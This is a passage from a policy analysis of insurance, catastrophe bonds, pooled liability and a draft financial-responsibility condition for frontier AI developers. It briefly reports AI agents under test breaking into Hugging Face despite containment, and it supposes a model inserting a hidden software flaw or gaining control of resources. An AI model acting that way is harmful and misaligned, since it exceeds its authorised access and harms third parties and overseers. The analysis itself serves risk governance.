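Policies would cover the developer instead of a particular model and would normally run for a year. A new training run at the frontier, a decision to release a model's weights, or capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated would reopen the terms, but ordinary updates would not. Weil draws on workers' compensation insurance, where the insurer charges a premium on the estimated payroll and corrects the premium at the end of the year. In a talk summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a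 Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he also proposed that the required cover rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

Weil accepts that an insurer has little reason to worry about a catastrophe that is very unlikely and would bankrupt it. For such risks it has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and would keep public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect. Someone in government would then have to understand the most extreme risks, which weakens his claim that the government would not need AI expertise.

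Weil and Trout also disagree about competition. Weil expects it to push insurers towards accurate prices, because an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims. Trout expects competing insurers to charge too little at first to win customers and collect data, so he prefers a single specialised insurer. Cyber insurance supports Trout on this point, because insurers kept checks light for fear of losing customers.

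### Punitive damages for near misses

Some disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Weil proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, when a failure does limited harm but could easily have ended in catastrophe. Courts would add punitive damages to the victims' compensation, based on the larger disaster the developer risked. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI explains that no court could enforce the judgment after an uninsurable catastrophe, so damages for that risk can be collected only after near misses.

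A hypothetical example shows how a court might set punitive damages for a near miss. A developer worth $50bn follows a practice with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1tn catastrophe. The expected harm is $100m a year, but the developer can lose only its $50bn, so ordinary liability costs it an expected $5m a year. If the practice also has a 1 in 20 chance each year of causing a near miss, punitive damages of $1.9bn per near miss would add the remaining $95m a year to the developer's expected liability.

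The method stops working when near misses are rare. If the chance of one were 1 in 1,000, the damages would have to be $95bn, more than the developer could pay. An essay published by the Institute for Law & AI acknowledges that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks when such "warning shots" are unlikely.

Developers might also learn to prevent the small incidents that lead to lawsuits while leaving the large danger in place. In a discussion of his essay *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this was a potential problem and answered that the formula should depend heavily on how far measures against the small harm also reduce the large one. That is sensible, but the court would have another quantity to estimate. Weil points out that the Hugging Face breach involved weakened safeguards and failed containment, which could also lead to much worse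 outcomes. Before awarding punitive damages for the breach, a court would have to decide how close it came to such an outcome.

### Catastrophe bonds as a licence condition

Investors could provide the money instead of insurers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. The article suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover as a licence condition. A bond would work in four steps:

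1. The developer sets up a separate legal entity, which sells the bond to investors.
2. The entity keeps the investors' money as collateral, typically in safe assets that are easy to sell.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly "coupon", which serves as the premium.
4. If a defined disaster occurs, the entity releases some or all of the collateral to fund payouts, and the investors lose that money.

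Because the entity would already hold the money, a regulator would not need to check whether an insurer could pay after a disaster, but it would need to examine the trigger for payment closely. A badly chosen trigger could prevent the money from being released while victims waited.

| Trigger | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Accurate | Slow; victims and investors may wait years |
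| A measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above a set amount | Fast | The event may not match the harm |
| AI losses across the whole industry pass a set total | Nobody has to prove which developer was responsible | Careful developers share the cost of others' failures |

The article suggests combining the first two. A measurable event would move the money into escrow, and a court's finding of liability would release it. This would secure the money quickly but would not speed up payment.

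The paper assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want a coupon of 10% to 14%, because nobody can model the risk well. If five developers each paid about $10m a year, the $50m would support roughly $350m to $500m of collateral. All five would share this collateral, which is not much more than the $300m of cover that OpenAI alone reportedly holds. The paper calls it a starting point and suggests that the market could reach $3bn to $5bn within years. If the expected loss were higher than the assumed 2%, the same payments would buy less cover.

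An AI disaster would probably also lower AI companies' share prices, so investors could lose money on the bond and their other holdings at once. Hurricanes rarely have this effect, which is part of the appeal of ordinary catastrophe bonds. The article suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

To reward safety, the proposal would tie each developer's coupon to a "Catastrophic Risk Index" compiled from independent assessments. It compares the index to credit ratings, which Weil uses as an example of what goes wrong when a company chooses its own assessor. Whoever compiled the index would need income that did not depend on the developers' goodwill.

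### Friedman's shared liability

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making leading developers collectively liable for any catastrophic damage that the responsible company cannot pay for. Developers would pay only after an accident, as reactor owners do under their retrospective premiums. The main purpose is to make developers watch one another, as the title of a shorter version, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025), indicates.

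If one of five developers caused $100bn of damage and could pay only $40bn, and the other four split the remaining $60bn equally, each would owe $15bn. A practice that had a 0.1% chance each year of causing this disaster at one company would therefore cost each rival an expected $15m a year, or $60m between them, so the rivals would have good reason to pay for inspections.

They would also need permission to inspect. Developers guard their models and training methods as trade secrets, and a company might use an inspection to learn from or delay a competitor. A neutral body like INPO, the nuclear industry's inspectorate, could reduce this problem.

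Sharing liability among five companies of equal size can increase the money available at most fivefold. The increase could be smaller, because a disaster severe enough to trigger the scheme might reduce the value of every AI company just when they had to pay.

### Whether insurers can judge a developer's safety

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurance almost certainly will not make AI safer or more secure. They expect insurers to set AI premiums, like most cyber premiums, without regard to a company's safety practices, because data on AI harms is scarce and quickly outdated, and most insurers lack the expertise to examine a model. They want regulators to require incident reports, audits and tests early on, and regard such rules as the only viable way to change how companies protect their models. They concede that regulators would face many of the same difficulties as insurers.

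Weil argues that insurers can cover AI without a history of losses because they need only a price at which they are willing to take the risk. They covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had such a history. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise predict that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, noting that cyber insurance also began on a tiny scale and is now a $16.5bn business in the United States. These precedents show that insurers can sell cover for a new risk, but Schwarcz and Wolff doubt whether the cover changes behaviour.

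Trout cites a more specific precedent, a 1981 study which found that reactor insurers' premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the government estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. Premiums also cover insurers' expenses, however, which may explain part of the gap, as with Dubin and Rothwell's similar finding. Trout also reports that insurers did not foresee an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, or the claims from businesses that closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. He concludes that insurers price a danger reasonably well once they have recognised it, and recommends compulsory exercises in which they work through possible AI disasters.

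Insurers could also test AI systems fairly cheaply, whereas they could not cause a meltdown to test a nuclear plant. But they would need access to the systems, and CSIS considers insurers' lack of information the most basic obstacle to AI cover. A licence condition could require developers to give their insurer access for testing, which few insurers could negotiate on their own.

Even if premiums did not depend on a company's precautions, Trout thinks they could still discourage excessive activity, because a developer that deployed its models more widely would pay more. But like Shavell's fixed premium, they would not make the developer more careful. Insurers could also refuse to cover a developer that lacked particular safeguards. Trout gives the example of protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads.

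This reply depends on insurers knowing which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on AI safeguards beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. They fear that insurers would settle for symbolic precautions and rely on lawyers to keep damaging evidence out of court. Trout shares the fear about evidence, and wants disclosure rules and liability without fault to make hiding it less worthwhile. He cites workers' compensation: after American states made employers clearly liable in the 1910s, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices also improved in those years, so insurers were only partly responsible for the fall.

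### Proving the cause, and losses that arrive together

A policy pays nothing if the victim cannot show that the developer is liable. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence about design, training and safety decisions. It proposes strict liability for frontier AI, which the law already imposes on blasting and storing explosives.

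Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove fault but must still prove what caused the harm. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of an attacker who uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write malware. The victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. None of the compulsory insurance schemes solves this, and Trout accepts that insurance works badly where nobody can trace a harm to its source. A bond that paid out on total AI losses would pay without anyone having to identify the developer, but someone would still have to decide which losses AI had caused.

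Other scholars doubt that strict liability is the right basis. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the rule for companies that develop and release foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many products depend. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* warns that expanding liability would substantially increase the cost of compensating injuries through insurance. Trout's scheme includes a cap partly to contain that cost.

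Because one defect in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims, Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to exclude such events or limit how much cover they sell. Trout agrees that pooling works poorly for rare disasters, but he values cover for the close supervision that a few very large policies should bring. His mandate would also have the developer carry the cover instead of spreading it over thousands of customers' policies. This would make the risk easier to supervise but would not reduce the loss.

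### Terrorism insurance as a model for a public backstop

The COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16tn, and Weil accepts that no private insurer could cover an AI disaster on that scale. He and Trout both look to the terrorism insurance programme for a way to extend cover beyond what the market can supply.

Before September 2001, American commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5bn. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices, and the premium for each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Some large building projects stopped because banks would not lend without the insurance. Trout fears that insurers could likewise cover AI risks without noticing, then withdraw after a disaster.

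The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires US insurers to offer terrorism cover. After a very large attack, insurers bear part of the loss and the government pays much of the rest. According to Weil, total payouts are capped at $100bn a year, but he thinks Congress could choose differently for AI.

An AI insurance programme might, for example, make insurers pay the first $20bn of losses and a fifth of the rest. In a $70bn disaster, insurers would pay $30bn and taxpayers $40bn. If the programme were capped at $100bn, it would cover about 0.6% of a loss as large as the pandemic's.

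Terrorism insurance covers businesses that are victims of an attack, whereas an AI developer's liability policy protects the company that caused the harm. A free government backstop for developers would therefore subsidise the risks they create. Trout suggests that the government charge them a premium based on risk and spend the money on safety. The government would then have to set a price for covering disasters that insurers had declined to price.

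Congress would also have to define which events qualify. Cyber insurers have asked for similar help, but Schwarcz and Wolff report that it is still unclear which cyber events the government considers catastrophic and what it would want from insurers in return.

### Lobbying, weaker regulators and small developers

Once insurers had to pay for AI disasters, they might lobby against any further liability. Trout offers three replies: lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, courts tend to award more against insured defendants, and a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. The study is the most relevant of these, because higher awards would give insurers more reason to lobby. But it covered the whole insurance industry, whereas a single AI insurer owned by the developers would have both its own interest in limiting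 liability and its owners' interest in doing so.

Public agencies could also lose the chance to build their own expertise if private insurers did most of the supervision. Trout calls this concern warranted and leaves a full answer to later work, but argues that the threat of government action can keep private supervision strict and that governments have sometimes adopted safety measures that insurers tried first. But the threat is credible only if an agency knows enough to act. A mandate that gave the agency the insurer's test results would help preserve that knowledge.

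Small developers might be unable to buy the cover. If the law allowed captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, the largest companies would insure themselves and their smaller rivals would face very high prices or find no cover. Trout would bar captives, apply the requirement only to the most advanced developers, and perhaps set the required cover according to each developer's activity.

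He also notes that insurers' exemption from much federal antitrust law does not protect boycotts, so a mutual could not arbitrarily refuse a member. But it could still charge a start-up competitor a $120m premium, which might keep the start-up out as effectively as a refusal, so a regulator would need the power to review the mutual's prices.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about aims

Evidence could narrow several of these disagreements. A regulator could ask insurers for firm quotes at $300m, $1bn and $2bn to test how accurate Trout's soundings were. It could also give several insurers access to the same models, check whether they ranked the developers alike, and compare the rankings with later incidents. Rankings that bore no relation to the incidents would support Schwarcz and Wolff's view. Incident reports could show whether small failures share causes with larger ones. Weil relies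 on that link for his near-miss damages and for his claim that preventing insurable harm also makes uninsurable disasters less likely. A short study could not establish how well insurers predict a once-in-a-century event.

Other disagreements are about what the law should achieve. Weil thinks the law is working as intended if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford its premium. Trout sees little success in a requirement that stops AI development altogether because nobody will sell the cover. Friedman's scheme would make a careful company pay for a careless rival, and a public backstop would make taxpayers pay. Legislators could agree on the size of the risk and still disagree about whether either arrangement is fair.

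Researchers might be able to test Trout's claim that liability far above $200bn would shrink the AI industry without making it more careful. If he is right, a legislature that wants rapid development has a reason to adopt the liability cap, and one that wants slower development has a reason to reject it.

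## How the regimes compare, and a draft condition for an AI developer

A legislature that wanted AI developers to carry cover would face the same practical choices as the regulators of reactors, rockets and trucks. The table compares how six groups of regulators have made five of them.

| Regime | How the amount is set | Who gets notice, and how early | Defences the insurer loses | Does self-insurance count? | Who pays above the limit |
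|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reactors | The most that insurers will sell on reasonable terms, now $500m | The operator tells the NRC of a renewal or replacement 30 days before a policy ends | After a serious release, most of the operator's own defences, including lack of negligence | Yes, with NRC approval | All owners of large reactors, then whatever Congress provides |
| Space launches | The FAA's calculated maximum loss, up to $500m for outsiders' claims | The FAA, 30 days, and it must approve the change | Bankruptcy, unpaid premiums, and one insured party's breach as a reason not to protect another | Yes, with money in reserve or escrow | The federal government up to a limit, if Congress provides the money; then the liable company |
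| Oil tankers | Tonnage, and in the US also hull type | 1992 Convention: the registry, three months. US: the Coast Guard and the operator, 30 days | Nearly all, except the owner's wilful misconduct | US: yes, on a financial test. Convention: for government ships | Convention: funds financed by oil receivers. US: a federal spill fund |
| Waste sites and fuel tanks | Fixed sums for accidents; a cost estimate for closing a waste site | Waste sites: the regulator, 60 days for accident cover and 120 for closure cover. Tanks: only the owner, 60 days, or 10 for non-payment | A closure insurer cannot leave once the regulator orders closure | Yes, on a financial test | The operator; taxpayers if it is insolvent |
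| Mines and wells | Coal: the cost of hiring a contractor. Federal wells: a minimum that the regulator can raise | Coal: the surety cannot cancel on land already disturbed | Not a liability policy; the surety owes the bond if the operator defaults | Coal: yes, within limits. Offshore wells: a good credit rating exempts a company from extra cover | State pools, earlier owners of offshore leases, or taxpayers |
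| Road vehicles | The cargo; in California, $5m for each maker of self-driving cars | The haulier, 35 days; FMCSA, 30 days | Bankruptcy and most policy terms, such as the list of covered trucks | Yes, with a satisfactory safety rating | The haulier; victims if it cannot pay |

Regulators use bonds for work that is certain to be needed and can be priced, and insurance for accidents that most operators will never have. A waste site involves both such work and the risk of accidents, and the Code of Federal Regulations requires separate proof of financial coverage for each.

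Regimes use pools, such as those funded by reactor owners and oil receivers, where one accident could cost more than insurers will cover for a single customer. A pool works only if its members can still pay when the money is needed, which was in doubt for West Virginia's coal pool.

This pattern explains the choice of instrument better than it explains the amount. The rules for launches, coal mines and waste-site closure tie the amount to an estimated cost, but most of the other rules do not.

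A frontier developer may need a bond, an insurance policy and a pool at once. A bond could fund the predictable task of guarding its model weights after it closes. Insurance could cover the uncertain risk that one of its models causes a serious accident, and a pool could cover the worst accidents, where losses could exceed any insurer's limit.

### When the duty would begin

The condition described here is an illustration that combines parts of the older regimes, and its amounts are assumptions. No legislature has proposed it. It would apply to every developer in the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier, including those just above the $1bn spending threshold, which are the most likely to lack the assets to pay a damages judgment.

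The main duty would begin before internal use. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a duty that began at public release would have come too late. Requiring full cover before any training would usually be too early, because a model that cannot yet act on anything can do little harm unless someone steals it. The nuclear rules make a similar distinction, requiring an operator to have $1m of cover to store fuel and $500m to run a large reactor.

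Developers often train agents by having them write and run code, so training and use overlap. A developer would therefore need full cover before a model first ran code or used other software, whether in training, in a test or in employees' daily work. This would apply even to tests the developer considered sealed off.

| Stage | Proof the developer would file |
|---|---|
| Before a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations | A bond for guarding the weights and responding to incidents |
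| Before the model first runs code or uses other software | A $500m liability policy and membership of the pool |
| Before customers can use the model | The insurer's confirmation that the policy covers that use |
| Before anyone outside the company receives the weights | Cover paid in advance for the following years |

### What changes would need new proof

The certificate would state the most capable model it covered. The Coast Guard uses a similar method for unpowered barges. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Evidence of Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels)*, a fleet certificate automatically covers every eligible barge up to the tonnage stated on it. An AI developer could likewise update or replace models below its ceiling without filing again. It would need new proof 30 days before it:

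- ran a model whose test results exceeded the ceiling;
- gave its models a new kind of access, such as control of industrial equipment;
- published a model's weights or transferred them to another company.

Between filings, the developer would have to report other material changes promptly, as the eCFR requires of reactor operators.

A model's test results depend on how the testers question it and which tools they connect, whereas a surveyor can measure a barge's tonnage once. The condition could add a simpler trigger, such as any training run that used more than twice the computing of the largest model already covered, though the doubling is another assumption. This trigger would miss improvements that need little computing and are made after the main training run, so the regulator would need both the model tests and the computing trigger.

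### What $2.3bn of cover would cost

The policy limit would be $500m, the same as at a large reactor site. Trout's contacts suggested rates of 6% to 10% for somewhat smaller policies. At those rates, the policy would cost $30m to $50m a year.

If an accident used up the policy, every developer in the pool would owe up to $300m. A pool of six, including the developer responsible, would provide up to $1.8bn. Each would have to guarantee its payment in advance, for example with a surety bond or a letter of credit. The table assumes that a guarantee costs 1% to 3% a year, the usual price of a coal bond.

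| Layer | Available after one accident | Yearly cost to each developer |
|---|---|---|
| Liability policy | $0.5bn | $30m to $50m |
| Six payments of $300m | $1.8bn | $3m to $9m for the guarantee |
| Total | $2.3bn | $33m to $59m |

A developer that had spent $10bn on AI over three years would pay 1% to 2% of its average yearly spending. One that had spent $1bn would pay 10% to 18%, so it might stay below the threshold or sell itself to a larger company.

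The total depends on several assumptions that could prove wrong:

- **An insurer will sell $500m of cover.** OpenAI reportedly has $300m. If that were the most available, the total would fall to $2.1bn.
- **The premium rate does not rise with the limit.** At 15%, the policy would cost $75m a year.
- **Six developers qualify.** With four, the total would be $1.7bn.
- **The responsible developer can pay.** If it went bankrupt and its guarantee also failed, the total would be $2bn.
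- **Legal costs do not count towards the limit.** If they did, victims would receive less.
- **Only one developer has an accident.** If all six used the same faulty software and each caused $500m of harm, insurers would owe $3bn after collecting $180m to $300m in premiums that year.

The FRONTIER Act, Illinois's SB 3444 and the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill all use about $1bn of property damage as a threshold for catastrophe. The policy would pay half of a $1bn loss, and each developer would contribute about $83m for the rest. The bills also count deaths and injuries. Compensation for a death in American general aviation averages $5.2m, and at that rate $2.3bn would compensate the families of about 440 people.

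Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16tn. The condition would pay about 14 cents for every $1,000 of a loss that size. If each developer owed $3bn instead of $300m, the total would rise to $18.5bn, still about 0.1% of the loss. The condition could therefore help with a disaster on that scale only by making it less likely. Weil expects some of the precautions that prevent insurable accidents to help prevent much larger ones too, including better protection against theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents.

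### Which claims the insurer must pay

The policy would mainly protect people who have no contract with the developer. Customers can often refuse to buy a dangerous product, and Trout finds that insurers can do less to improve safety where markets already discourage harm. A business customer could also negotiate a warranty or buy its own insurance.

The insurer would have to pay victims even if the developer had missed a premium, given false answers, broken a required safeguard or gone bankrupt. It could then try to recover the money from the developer. If a customer misused a model, the insurer would still have to pay for any harm the developer was liable for. If the insurer proved wilful misconduct by the developer's own managers, the pool would pay from the first dollar, much as the 1992 Fund can compensate victims when a tanker's insurer successfully refuses to pay.

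In return, the developer would have to let its insurer test models and read incident records. The insurer would have to give the regulator the results.

The policy could still exclude the accidents that most concern the regulator. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* requires a launch company's certificate to specify every exclusion. If an exclusion may be considered usual, the company must also certify that nobody sells cover for that risk at a reasonable cost. A similar rule would let the AI regulator see which harms insurers had declined to cover, and the regulator could then make the pool cover them.

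The regulator would also set the certificate's wording. Tankers already have a standard certificate, annexed to the treaty text in the Centre for International Law's *1992 International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage* (2020).

### Self-insurance and losses above $2.3bn

The draft condition would not allow a developer to insure itself for the first $500m. Under the test for hazardous-waste sites, an operator without an investment-grade rating would need working capital and tangible net worth of $3bn each to self-insure that amount. Some of the largest technology companies could easily pass that test, but self-insurance would remove the outside examination that seems to have helped with Texas's oil wells.

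The developer would still bear the first $50m of any loss, so that it has its own money at stake. The insurer would pay victims that amount and then collect it from the developer. The $50m figure is an assumption, and a smaller company might need a lower one so that the insurer doesn't demand collateral for the full amount.

Self-insurance is more reasonable for the $300m pool payment, because developers would also have an interest in checking one another. A company with liquid assets worth six times its payment, or $1.8bn, could do without a bond or letter of credit. The test would need to be repeated often. *How to establish and maintain evidence of financial responsibility*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires self-insured shipowners to tell the Coast Guard within five days of learning that their working capital or net worth has fallen below the required amount. An AI developer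 could have the same deadline.

Above $2.3bn, victims could claim against the responsible developer's remaining assets. Unlike the Price-Anderson Act, the condition would not cap the developer's liability. It also would not promise federal money. A company that expects a government rescue has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call charity hazard. Refusing to promise a rescue reduces this problem only if companies believe that no rescue will come. After a disaster, the government would probably help victims anyway, and the developer might benefit.

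### Duties that a bond could cover

Some of a developer's duties resemble restoring a coal mine, because the regulator can list the tasks and ask contractors to price them. The costs in this example are invented.

| Work for the contractor | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded storage for encrypted weights | 5 years × $2m | $10m |
| Staff to control access to the weights | 8 people × $250,000 × 5 years | $10m |
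| Yearly security tests | 5 × $400,000 | $2m |
| Investigators and engineers after an incident | 50 people × 60 days × $3,000 | $9m |
| Notices to affected users | 10m notices × $0.50 | $5m |
| Overheads and contingencies | 25% of the above | $9m |
| Bond required | | $45m |

At 1% to 3%, the bond would cost $450,000 to $1.35m a year. The developer could also bond other tasks with a definite end, such as keeping test records for six years or moving customers to another service when the developer closes. The regulator would release the money for guarding the weights once an inspector confirmed that the developer had destroyed every copy or that another licensed company had taken over the weights.

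Unlike a mine pit, the weights may be a bankrupt developer's most valuable asset, so its creditors will want to sell them. The bond would pay for guards but would not restrict who could buy the weights. The licence should therefore require any buyer to prove its own cover before it receives them, and lawmakers would need to make sure that this rule still applied in bankruptcy.

A bond would not suit compensation for deaths, a failed power grid or an epidemic, because nobody can estimate those costs for a particular developer in advance. It would not suit a duty to recover stolen weights either, since no contractor can promise to find every copy. A regulator also could not ask for a bond to cover the work of making an unsafe model safe, because an engineer can quote for a fixed number of tests but not for research that may never succeed.

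For incident response, the regulator can estimate the cost of two months of investigation and ten million notices, but not the cost of repairing every computer that an agent might damage. The bond would therefore pay for the investigation and notices, and the liability policy would cover the damage.

### Running a 60-day cancellation

To end its cover, an insurer would have to notify both the developer and the regulator. The 60-day notice period would start once both had received the notice, and would be no shorter if the developer hadn't paid its premium. The insurer could therefore lose $5m to $8m in unpaid premium during that period, and would probably ask for a deposit.

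The notice would also have to include the insurer's reason for leaving. American tanker rules already require a guarantor to give its reason, if known. An insurer that leaves because it has found a dangerous fault presents the regulator with a different problem than one that is closing its whole AI business.

Suppose both recipients get the notice on 1 March 2027.

| Day | What the developer does | What the regulator does |
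|---|---|---|
| 0 (1 March) | Begins looking for cover and gives its test records to other insurers | Reads the reason; inspects immediately if it concerns safety |
| 30 (31 March) | Without a firm offer, stops new training runs and releases | Checks that the bond for guarding the weights is in force |
| 45 (15 April) | Files proof of new cover, or warns customers that service may end | Approves the new cover, or orders an orderly shutdown |
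| 60 (30 April) | Without new cover, stops running its models and moves the weights to secure storage | Verifies the storage, and draws on the bond if the developer has failed to act |

A shutdown order before day 60 would keep the old policy in force for the stored weights. EPA's wording for closure insurance has a similar effect. The AI cover could end on terms like those for spacecraft. If a vehicle aborts its reentry and stays in orbit, its insurance must continue until the FAA decides that the risk is small enough.

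Sixty days may be too short to find a replacement. A new insurer would need to test the developer's models, and the regulator would need to check the insurer. The Coast Guard wants a request to approve a new tanker guarantor at least 90 days before the operator needs its certificate. If the AI regulator worked at the same pace, an insurer it had not already approved could not take over in time. The regulator would need to keep a list of approved insurers or require 120 days' notice. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cancellation or nonrenewal by a provider of financial assurance* requires that much notice from the sureties and banks that provide financial assurance for fuel tanks. Longer notice would protect customers from a sudden shutdown, but would keep a worried insurer exposed for twice as long.

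### Released weights

The cancellation procedure assumes that the developer can stop running its models. Once the developer has published the weights, other people can run copies on their own computers, and suspending the developer's licence does not affect them. The developer cannot recall the copies, so no regulator could certify that the weights were back in secure storage.

The developer would therefore have to buy long-lasting cover before it published the weights. At 6% to 10% a year, five years of a $500m policy would cost $150m to $250m in advance, ignoring discounts. Five years matches the period of responsibility in the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill. Insurers might charge much more, because they could not require new safeguards after release.

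The price could end most open releases by the companies it applied to. Supporters of open models would object that a safety rule favored companies that keep their weights secret, and they would have a strong case for any model whose tests showed little danger. The regulator could reduce the required amount for such models, as EPA's regional officials can for a low-risk waste site. It could do little about weights published abroad, because a foreign developer with no American business would fall outside the requirement, like a tanker that passes the coast without entering port.

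Theft of the weights has the same effect as publication, but the developer does not choose the date. The policy in force at the time of the theft would have to cover harm from the stolen copies. The condition could ensure this by treating the loss of control over the weights as the insured event, even if no one misused them until years later.

### Harm that appears after the policy ends

Suppose a model inserts a hidden flaw into a company's software in January 2027, the developer's cover ends on 30 April 2027, and criminals use the flaw in 2029. A claims-made policy with the fuel-tank rule's six-month reporting period would cover only claims reported by 30 October 2027. The victim would have no insurer to claim against, even though the developer was insured when its model inserted the flaw.

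An occurrence policy would be better if it defined when the harm occurred. The condition would use the date of the model's own act or, if someone misused a model that the developer still controlled, the date of the misuse. A victim would still need records to prove the date, and experts might disagree about which model wrote the flawed code, as they do about which tank leaked.

If insurers will sell only claims-made cover, the regulator could accept a six-year reporting period as a compromise, but the developer's old claims would then share a single limit. The regulator could require a separate limit for the reporting period, which would raise the premium.

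### Insurers that leave for other reasons

An insurer may withdraw coverage because hurricanes have reduced its capital, a reinsurer has changed its terms or new owners dislike AI. The developer might then have to stop operating, even though its models are no more dangerous than before. Its customers would lose their service, and a hospital or bank might face greater risks from a sudden shutdown than from a few more weeks of uninsured use.

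The pool could sell temporary cover in these cases. At an assumed rate of 15% a year, 90 days of a $500m policy would cost about $18.5m. The high price would encourage the developer to find an ordinary insurer. The regulator would have to decide who qualified, because the pool's other members would be competitors that might gain from the shutdown. The regulator would refuse temporary cover if an inspection confirmed a serious safety fault.

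Temporary cover would help one developer, but it might not work if every insurer left after a major accident. The pool's members would already owe up to $300m each and might be unable to support six new policies. If lawmakers wanted development to continue, the AI regulator would need the power to suspend the requirement, like EPA's for fuel tanks, and would have to replace the insurers' checks with its own. Lawmakers could leave that power out if they wanted development to stop until someone would insure it.
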